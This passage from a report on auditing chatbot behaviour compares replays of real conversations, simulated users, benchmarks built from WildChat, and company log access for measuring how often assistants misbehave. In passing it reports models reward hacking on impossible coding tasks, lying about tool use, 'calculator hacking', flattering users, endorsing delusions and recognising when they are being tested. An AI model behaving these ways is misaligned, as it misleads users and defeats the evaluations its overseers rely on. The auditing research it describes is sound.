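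To find out what had gone wrong, the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own recent conversations and compared the results with its real replies. They had not picked the conversations for misbehaviour, so selection could not explain the difference. They found that most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product, not from changes in what people asked. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

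The setup around a model can make a behaviour many times more or less common, even when the company that built the product runs the replay. OpenAI says it has since fixed the likely main cause. Outsiders who replay donated conversations through the API know much less about the product, and they have no later sample of real conversations to check their results against.

Tool use is also hard to replay, because a search result or a file may have changed since the original conversation. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. The simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time and records of past tool results. A GPT-5.4 model then compared real and simulated sessions and tried to pick the real one. When the simulating model had these aids, the GPT-5.4 model picked the simulated session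 49.5% of the time, close to guessing, compared with 11.6% without them. Donated transcripts seldom include the files and tool records that made this possible.

### Whether models recognise a replay as a test

A replay consists of real users' messages, so models should find it harder to recognise as a test than a written evaluation. Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways, including how often it reasoned about who might be checking or grading its work.

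| Measure | Real conversations | Replays | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 called the transcript a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Its reasoning considered oversight or grading | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |
| Its reasoning mentioned that its behaviour was being tested | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8%, in tests for misbehaviour |

By these measures, the replays were nearly indistinguishable from real use. This is probably their clearest advantage over written tests, and outsiders could have the same advantage if they have genuine conversations to replay.

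Careful anonymisation can weaken the advantage of replaying real conversations. *DelusionEval*'s software replaced real names with invented full names, sometimes with professional titles. These look odd in a casual chat, and a model might take them as a sign of a test. The conversations also contain another chatbot's replies, and a model might detect that these are not in its own style.

### Replaying WildChat

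Sheahan and Carroll tried the same method with public data. They took about 100,000 WildChat conversations, had five OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in each, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real ChatGPT use. 95% of the estimates were within about 11-fold of the real rate, and the typical error was much smaller. In a related comparison of three of the models, Williams and colleagues found an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent ChatGPT conversations.

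An auditor could use such estimates to distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in a hundred replies from one that occurs once in a hundred thousand. The estimates are much less useful for choosing between two similar models. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, when guessing would give 50%.

Replaying WildChat conversations revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, even though the conversations predate the model, so old conversations can expose a new fault. But for six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, so they also can't show much about what happens after hours of talk.

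Sheahan and Carroll ran the models with the same safety systems as the real product. An outside auditor can't do that, so these results show how well WildChat's conversations stand in for current ones, but not how accurate an outsider's whole replay would be. Outside auditors usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only slightly, from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but made it much harder to tell when a model was concealing its uncertainty.

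Like any sample, a replay can also miss very rare disasters, whereas a tester who suspects one can write prompts to provoke it.

### Simulated users compared with real logs

Testers can also simulate users to explore situations that no donor has shared. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, SIM-VAIL. Each of its 30 simulated users combines one of five psychological vulnerabilities, such as mania or depression, with one of six aims, such as getting help with a risky plan.

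Chatbots behaved worst with users who had symptoms of psychosis or mania. They behaved better with healthy users who had the same six aims, so the aims alone did not explain the results. Logs of real conversations seldom allow such a comparison, because researchers cannot repeat a conversation with a user who differs only in being healthy.

The simulated conversations were also fairly convincing. Twenty-seven clinicians rated 488 exchanges and judged 80% broadly plausible or genuine and only 1% clearly artificial. When they rated how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was, their ratings correlated slightly better with the model's (.49) than with each other's (.41). But the plausibility of individual exchanges doesn't show that the collection as a whole resembles what vulnerable people write, or how often they write it.

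SIM-VAIL also instructed its simulated users to provoke a failure, and a conversation could end early if the simulating model classified the attempt as successful. Concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on, as it did in DelusionEval, but SIM-VAIL's simulated users may have pushed harder with each message. DelusionEval better separates the effect of a longer conversation from the effect of a user pushing harder, because it adds earlier messages while leaving the user's latest one unchanged. It can also include hundreds of earlier messages, although those all come from people whose conversations had already gone badly.

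Simulated and real conversations can rank models in nearly the same order. Sheahan and Carroll compared a ranking from 10,000 replayed WildChat conversations with one from Petri, a tool in which one model invents situations to test another. Across 11 models, the rankings correlated at .97, although Petri's situations involve deception and other serious dangers and WildChat mostly contains everyday requests. The researchers suggest that everyday faults may predict serious ones, or that Petri's overall scores may also mostly reflect everyday faults. If the second is true, neither ranking would be a good guide to rare and serious failures.

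### Building a benchmark from WildChat

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched WildChat for messages that could lead a chatbot to act like a human friend, rather than replaying a random sample. They wrote rules against behaviour such as claiming to have feelings, flattering the user or offering itself as a substitute for human company. A small model screened about 1.4 million English opening messages, and stronger models checked the ones it kept. Removing near-duplicates left 322 real messages.

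To get more messages, the researchers had models rewrite other WildChat messages to make a violation more likely while keeping the topic and tone. This added 647 rewrites, which make up two thirds of the benchmark's 969 messages. Seven people tried to pick the real message from pairs of real and rewritten ones. For the rewrites that entered the benchmark, they were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. People who consistently choose the wrong message are detecting some difference, and they may have found the rewrites more natural than the real messages. The researchers, however, take the result to mean that people could not tell the two apart.

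Violation rates varied widely among the 26 models. Grok-3 broke the rules in 67.3% of checks, while Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, broke them in 13.8%, the lowest rate. Claude Opus 5.5 broke them in 28.6%. These rates don't apply to everyday conversations, because the team chose messages likely to cause violations. The team didn't use either Grok model's replies to choose the messages, so the kind of selection that affected GPT-4o in DelusionEval can't explain Grok's improvement.

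xAI could have trained Grok-4.7 on the benchmark, because the messages had been public since May 2026. To check for this, Huang and colleagues kept back 229 longer WildChat conversations in which the first reply was acceptable but a later one broke a rule. Models broke the rules more often in these, but Grok-4.7 still had one of the two lowest rates. Its improvement therefore extends beyond the published messages, though only to conversations of two to five turns.

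Results from older Grok models would have given a different impression. Grok-4 scored worst in SIM-VAIL, and Grok 4.20 endorsed more delusions than any other model in DelusionEval. The tests measured different things, so they can't show how much each version improved, but one version's results clearly can't be assumed to hold for the next.

### Giving transcripts to an automated auditor

Auditors can also give a model transcripts that show another model's weaknesses and have it design new tests from them. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, tried this with Petri. They let the auditing model read how the target model had behaved on an existing benchmark, including examples of good and bad behaviour, before it designed its own test. They looked for three faults in coding agents: obeying harmful instructions, giving in to a user who insists on a bad change,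 and reward hacking, which here meant cheating on impossible programming tasks.

Giving the auditor transcripts along with the benchmark's abstract, a short summary of what it tested and how, made a consistent difference only for reward hacking. Scores for it rose in all four pairings of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. Most of the increase remained when Slater and colleagues provided the abstract without any transcripts. The description of the test seems to have helped the auditor more than examples of the target failing it.

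These were records of benchmark runs, not conversations with users. Donated chats might help an auditor more, because they contain situations that nobody has summarised in an abstract. Researchers could test this by giving one auditor a set of donated chats and another a one-paragraph description of the failures in them. If both found the same faults, the auditing model would not need donors' private conversations.

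## Would access to the companies' own logs be better evidence?

OpenAI could check its replays against real conversations because it had its own logs. A company's logs also include recent conversations with current models, and conversations from people who would never donate theirs. An auditor trying to find out how often an assistant misbehaves would rather have those logs than any donated collection.

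Nicholas calls outsiders' lack of access to company logs the "use case information gap". In 2024, many companies let researchers probe their products for harmful uses but told them nothing about how people used those products. Companies have published much more about usage since then, and in 2026 Anthropic let outsiders investigate their own questions using its logs, but did not let them read the conversations.

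### What a denominator adds

*Who's in Charge?*, a study by Anthropic, examined about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. It looked for conversations in which Claude might distort what users believed, valued or did, for example by agreeing with a user that someone was persecuting them. A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in roughly one conversation in 1,300.

At that rate, the sample would contain about 1,150 such conversations. A random sample of 25,000 would contain about 19, and a random sample of 145, the number of companion chats Chu and colleagues analysed, would probably contain none. The Stanford logs contain many delusional exchanges but can't be used to estimate a rate.

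Knowing the total number of conversations on each topic also helps auditors compare risk across topics. Anthropic found higher rates of severe risk in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. An auditor who had only the harmful transcripts couldn't tell whether severe risk was more common in these conversations or people just had more of them.

The count of harmful conversations is much less certain than the total number of conversations. If Claude, which did the labelling, wrongly flagged one in every 2,600 harmless conversations as severe, about half of the severe cases would be false alarms, and the study's small human check could not have detected such a rare error. The study measured the potential for harm, not actual harm, so it can't show how many users came to believe something false.

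### What company reports leave out

Even a company with complete logs may study only part of them. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, which the company called the largest study of consumer ChatGPT use to date, excluded messages from people who were logged out, were under 18 or had opted out of training. It also excluded messages from deleted and banned accounts, according to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT*. Privacy justifies some of these exclusions, but an auditor could not use the study to learn how ChatGPT treats users under 18.

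Companies also choose what to measure, and much of what they publish is about work. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares three such studies. Anthropic sorted about a million conversations into specific job tasks, Microsoft sorted about 200,000 into broader work activities, and OpenAI reported about a million in even broader groups. OpenAI also publishes regularly updated totals through its Signals programme, which it says will inform workforce decisions and economic policy. An auditor couldn't use any of these categories to determine whether an assistant had flattered someone or invented a source.

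The companies' figures can be hard to reconcile, even on how people use AI for work. Google reports that people tried to automate a task from start to finish in less than 10% of conversations about non-routine cognitive work. Anthropic classified 45% of its sampled Claude conversations as automation, according to MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026). Claude's users may delegate more, or Anthropic may define automation more broadly. An auditor with both companies' logs could apply one definition to them, but no outsider has that access.

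Gupta and colleagues, who found a lot of fan fiction and erotica in WildChat, point out that recent company reports on usage don't mention erotic or pornographic content.

### Three outside groups and Claude's logs

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three research groups design studies of its users' conversations. Anthropic believes this was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data. The groups came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

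They used Anthropic Insights, the tool that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues introduced as Clio. A researcher writes a question, such as whether the assistant pushes back on the user, and Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample. If the question has a fixed set of answers, the software counts how often each occurs. If it is open-ended, the software groups similar answers into clusters and Claude describes each cluster. The researcher receives the descriptions and counts, but never the conversations.

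Anthropic staff reviewed every cluster before passing it on. The table uses figures from Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

| Group | Sample, April to May 2026 | Subject | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations in them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | How people share work with Claude | 1.9% | 4.28% |
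| Oxford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | How people feel while using Claude | 3.33%, plus all results for one question | 3.85% |
| METR | About 250,000 Claude Code conversations | How much time coding agents save | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic says it shared most clusters about misuse but withheld those that described how users had got around its safeguards. It told the researchers why whenever it withheld one. This policy is reasonable, because publishing such methods could help other people copy them. But an auditor who wanted to know how well the safeguards worked would need the withheld clusters, even if they were a small share of the total.

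The samples also left out a lot of Claude's use, including all conversations from business customers on Team or Enterprise plans and from developers using the API. METR's sample came only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

The contracts let Anthropic review the research only for user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, confidential company information and accuracy. Anthropic asked for corrections to how the groups described its method, but the groups were free to publish unflattering conclusions. They had real independence, but it was limited because Anthropic paid for the runs, made the final decision about which data to share, and chose groups it already knew and trusted. The Center for Humane Technology warns that researchers who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to publish bad news. A contract can protect the current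 study, but this risk remains because the contract doesn't guarantee access for later studies.

Before releasing the clusters publicly, Anthropic gave them to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify someone. The specialists couldn't identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description included distinctive wording from the software. Anthropic concluded that this exposed nobody, but it still plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially. This will protect people better, but also hide more of the rare behaviours an auditor might be looking for.

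The early findings show what outsiders can learn this way. The Stanford group found that in over half of conversations, people delegated work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such work themselves. METR's preliminary results suggest that newer models save users more time.

### Questions that worked on WildChat

Anthropic's researchers refine their questions over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't do that, because every new set of results from Claude's users would have needed another privacy review. Anthropic had them practise on WildChat instead, where they could read the conversations and check the answers. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when used on Claude conversations. Anthropic attributes this to WildChat's larger share of casual and creative use.

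Suppose a researcher groups conversations by the role the assistant plays for the user. WildChat conversations might separate clearly into storyteller, translator and tutor, while Claude's traffic might include a large "ghostwriter" cluster that combines a solicitor's letter to a court with a student's essay. Someone who saw only the cluster's name and size wouldn't know that it mixed two very different uses.

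Nobody outside Anthropic could read the conversations to find such mistakes, and Anthropic says its own employees don't read them either when they use the tool for research. The company removed one of Oxford's questions because it "strongly suspected" that the wording had produced misleading descriptions. Mistakes that produce plausible descriptions are much less likely to raise suspicion.

The problem is worse for questions about an assistant's faults. If a question asks what Claude did wrong and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will find something wrong in every conversation. The instructions for naming clusters also favour clear descriptions of harm, so ordinary agreement can end up under the label "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic therefore warns against using these clusters to estimate how common a harm is, and recommends using questions with fixed answers instead. A company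 has an obvious interest in giving this warning, but the warning is sound because two runs on the same conversations produce different clusters.

In its original tests of the tool, Anthropic found that about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit the description of their cluster. Those tests covered only conversation topics. Anthropic says it did not validate the tool on questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions, the questions a behavioural audit depends on.

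Oxford's early results showed that people were more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back when it refused or disagreed. But these results may be less reliable because Claude judged both sides of each conversation, so a friendly tone on one side could have influenced its judgement of the other. METR had a better check, because it knew from an earlier study how long developers had taken over certain tasks. It compared Claude's estimates with those times without reading anyone's chats, and the two were correlated.

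If some Claude users donated their recent conversations, outside researchers could test their questions on chats much closer to Claude's real traffic than WildChat's, and label those chats by hand to measure Claude's errors. The donors wouldn't need to be typical in every respect, but the test would still miss errors that occur only in conversations people don't donate.

### The AI Observatory and the work filter

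Outsiders can also test a company's method on conversations they already have. The AI Observatory, a public project led by Anka Reuel of Stanford and Shayne Longpre, a recent MIT graduate, did this with 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets. Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* reports that these conversations contain 85,633 turns between about 5,000 people and 52 models, from 2023 to 2025. The sources include WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M, ShareGPT and shared Grok chats. Guo describes all the conversations as collected with consent, which is doubtful for those gathered from shared links.

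The project tested the filter behind Anthropic's reports on AI and the economy. The first of these, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), matched Claude conversations to tasks in a US government database of occupations. According to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), Deep Ganguli of Anthropic said the team filtered its sample "down to only conversations that are actually about work". The same article reports that the largest category, mostly software work, made up 37.2% of queries sent to Claude, but this was its share of the work conversations left after filtering. If the filter had removed half of the original sample, software work would have made up only about 19% of that sample.

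The AI Observatory's researchers reproduced the filter and applied it to their own collection, where it removed 48% of the conversations. MINT Research's summary of Guo's full article gives the shares in the first two columns below. The last two columns are calculated from those shares, assuming the second column describes the conversations the filter kept.

| Subject | Share of removed conversations | Comparison share | Implied share of the whole collection | Implied share of such conversations removed |
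|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and relationships | 44.2% | 31.2% | 37% | 57% |
| Harassment and hate | 27.5% | 5.66% | 16% | 82% |
| Sexual content | 16.7% | 2.4% | 9% | 87% |

MINT Research attributes the comparison shares to "Anthropic's analysis", which could mean either the conversations that the reproduced filter kept or Anthropic's own data about Claude. The first is more likely, because Anthropic would have little reason to measure harassment in reports about jobs. In that case, both groups would come from the same collection with the same labels, so the filter would account for the whole difference. If the shares come from Anthropic's own data, part of the difference could come from who uses Claude or how Anthropic labels conversations.

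On either reading, the 48% depends on the sample, because a filter for work removes more conversations when more of them are personal. Much of WildChat is fiction, some of it erotic, and about 16% of its conversations involve harassment or hate, so it is unlikely to resemble Claude's traffic. The result shows that a report based on this filter would miss most sexual and abusive conversations in a collection like WildChat, but not that Anthropic left out 48% of Claude's use.

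The criticism also applies less to Anthropic's later work. Its January report (Anthropic, 2026) separates personal, educational and work use, and MINT Research gives the work share as 46%. Anthropic told Guo that its reports follow its teams' specific research questions. This is a fair defence of a study about jobs, but it is also why outsiders with other questions need their own data.

The AI Observatory also found differences between assistants. People used Anthropic's models more for coding, Gemini more for role-play and socialising, ChatGPT more for homework, and Grok more for news and politics. Misinformation was concentrated in the Grok conversations. But the project gathered some of those conversations from shared links, and Zu found that political conversations were more than five times as common in shared links as in WildChat. Some of Grok's apparent difference may therefore come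 from how the conversations were collected.

The project publishes labels for 145 features of the conversations and their messages, but doesn't redistribute the text. Several of the original datasets are public, so researchers who doubt a label can look for the conversation there, which outsiders can't do with Anthropic's clusters.

### Building donation into the products

Exporting a chat history takes several steps, and many people who agree to donate never finish. Nicholas recommends that companies build donation tools into their products, and also research APIs that would let users send their chat logs directly to a study. Nicholas thinks APIs could be the easiest option for researchers and the most private for users. A simple button might help people who give up on the export, but not those who change their minds about donating.

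Researchers at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics made a similar proposal in Tech Policy Press in 2023. They argued that donation would serve the companies' interests because, without research on ordinary use, the public would hear mainly about failures that testers deliberately provoked.

They also argued that donating chats avoids a privacy problem with social media feeds, which contain other people's posts, because OpenAI's terms give users ownership of both their messages and the replies. But donating a chat can still compromise the privacy of other people named in it, even if the user owns the text.

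Through a donation tool, the company could also supply the system prompt and the memories its software gave the model before each reply, which no current export contains. The Center for Humane Technology wants researchers to be able to study how memory and tools affect a conversation, follow an anonymised person across many sessions, and connect transcripts to measures such as loneliness. Anthropic's pilot did none of this, because each study drew a separate random sample and the researchers saw only totals. By following donors over time, Karnam and colleagues found that people came to disclose more kinds of personal information.

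The Center proposes that companies agree on a shared system for answering researchers' questions, so that one query could run on several companies' logs. The proposal is based on Sentinel, which the US Food and Drug Administration uses to monitor the safety of medicines. Hospitals and insurers keep their patients' records and share only the answers to queries. But a regulator runs Sentinel, whereas in Anthropic's pilot the company that made the product also ran the queries and decided what to release.

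Because companies may refuse, the Center also wants large-scale donation, and points to UK Biobank, where half a million volunteers have shared their health data. One chat panel is already far larger than the donation studies described earlier. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* draws on 73,852 people in the United States who shared their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. The published figures cover 3.4 million conversations from the adults among them.

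About one in ten of these conversations was mainly about health, close to the 10.1% in Karnam and colleagues' much smaller group of donors. The share rose to about one in eight around five or six in the morning. These figures cover only what people asked, because the model sorted the conversations using only the users' messages. To use the panel for an audit, the team would also have to label ChatGPT's replies. The panel's size also doesn't remove selection bias.

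### What law and courts can compel

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to give approved researchers access to data for studying serious risks to society. A service is very large if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and the European Commission has designated it as such. The procedure for requesting non-public data took effect in October 2025.

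The New York University researchers noted in 2023 that no generative AI company had reached the threshold. OpenAI has since reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature alone. But the duty begins only after the Commission designates a service, and the Act was written for platforms and search engines. Designating ChatGPT as a search engine could lead to disputes over whether researchers may see a private conversation about someone's marriage. The Act more easily covers assistants inside services that the Commission has already designated, such as Grok on X. Even then, a company can ask to change a data request if fulfilling it would expose trade secrets or create a serious security risk.

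Anton Leicht, whose proposals MINT Research summarises, wants a law requiring AI developers to share detailed usage data with statistical agencies. An agency with this data could apply the same definition of automation to Google's and Anthropic's logs. But it would need a further mandate to study how assistants behave, because Leicht's purpose is to track their effect on jobs.

Courts can obtain the conversations themselves. In the copyright case that the New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The obligation to keep new logs lasted until September. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI wanted to search them and hand over only the relevant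 ones, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

The 20 million conversations are a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, so researchers could use them to estimate how often ChatGPT behaved in a particular way during those years, which donated collections don't allow. But a protective order limits who can read them and for what purpose. The publishers' lawyers and experts can search them for copied journalism, while a researcher studying sycophancy would have no right to see them.
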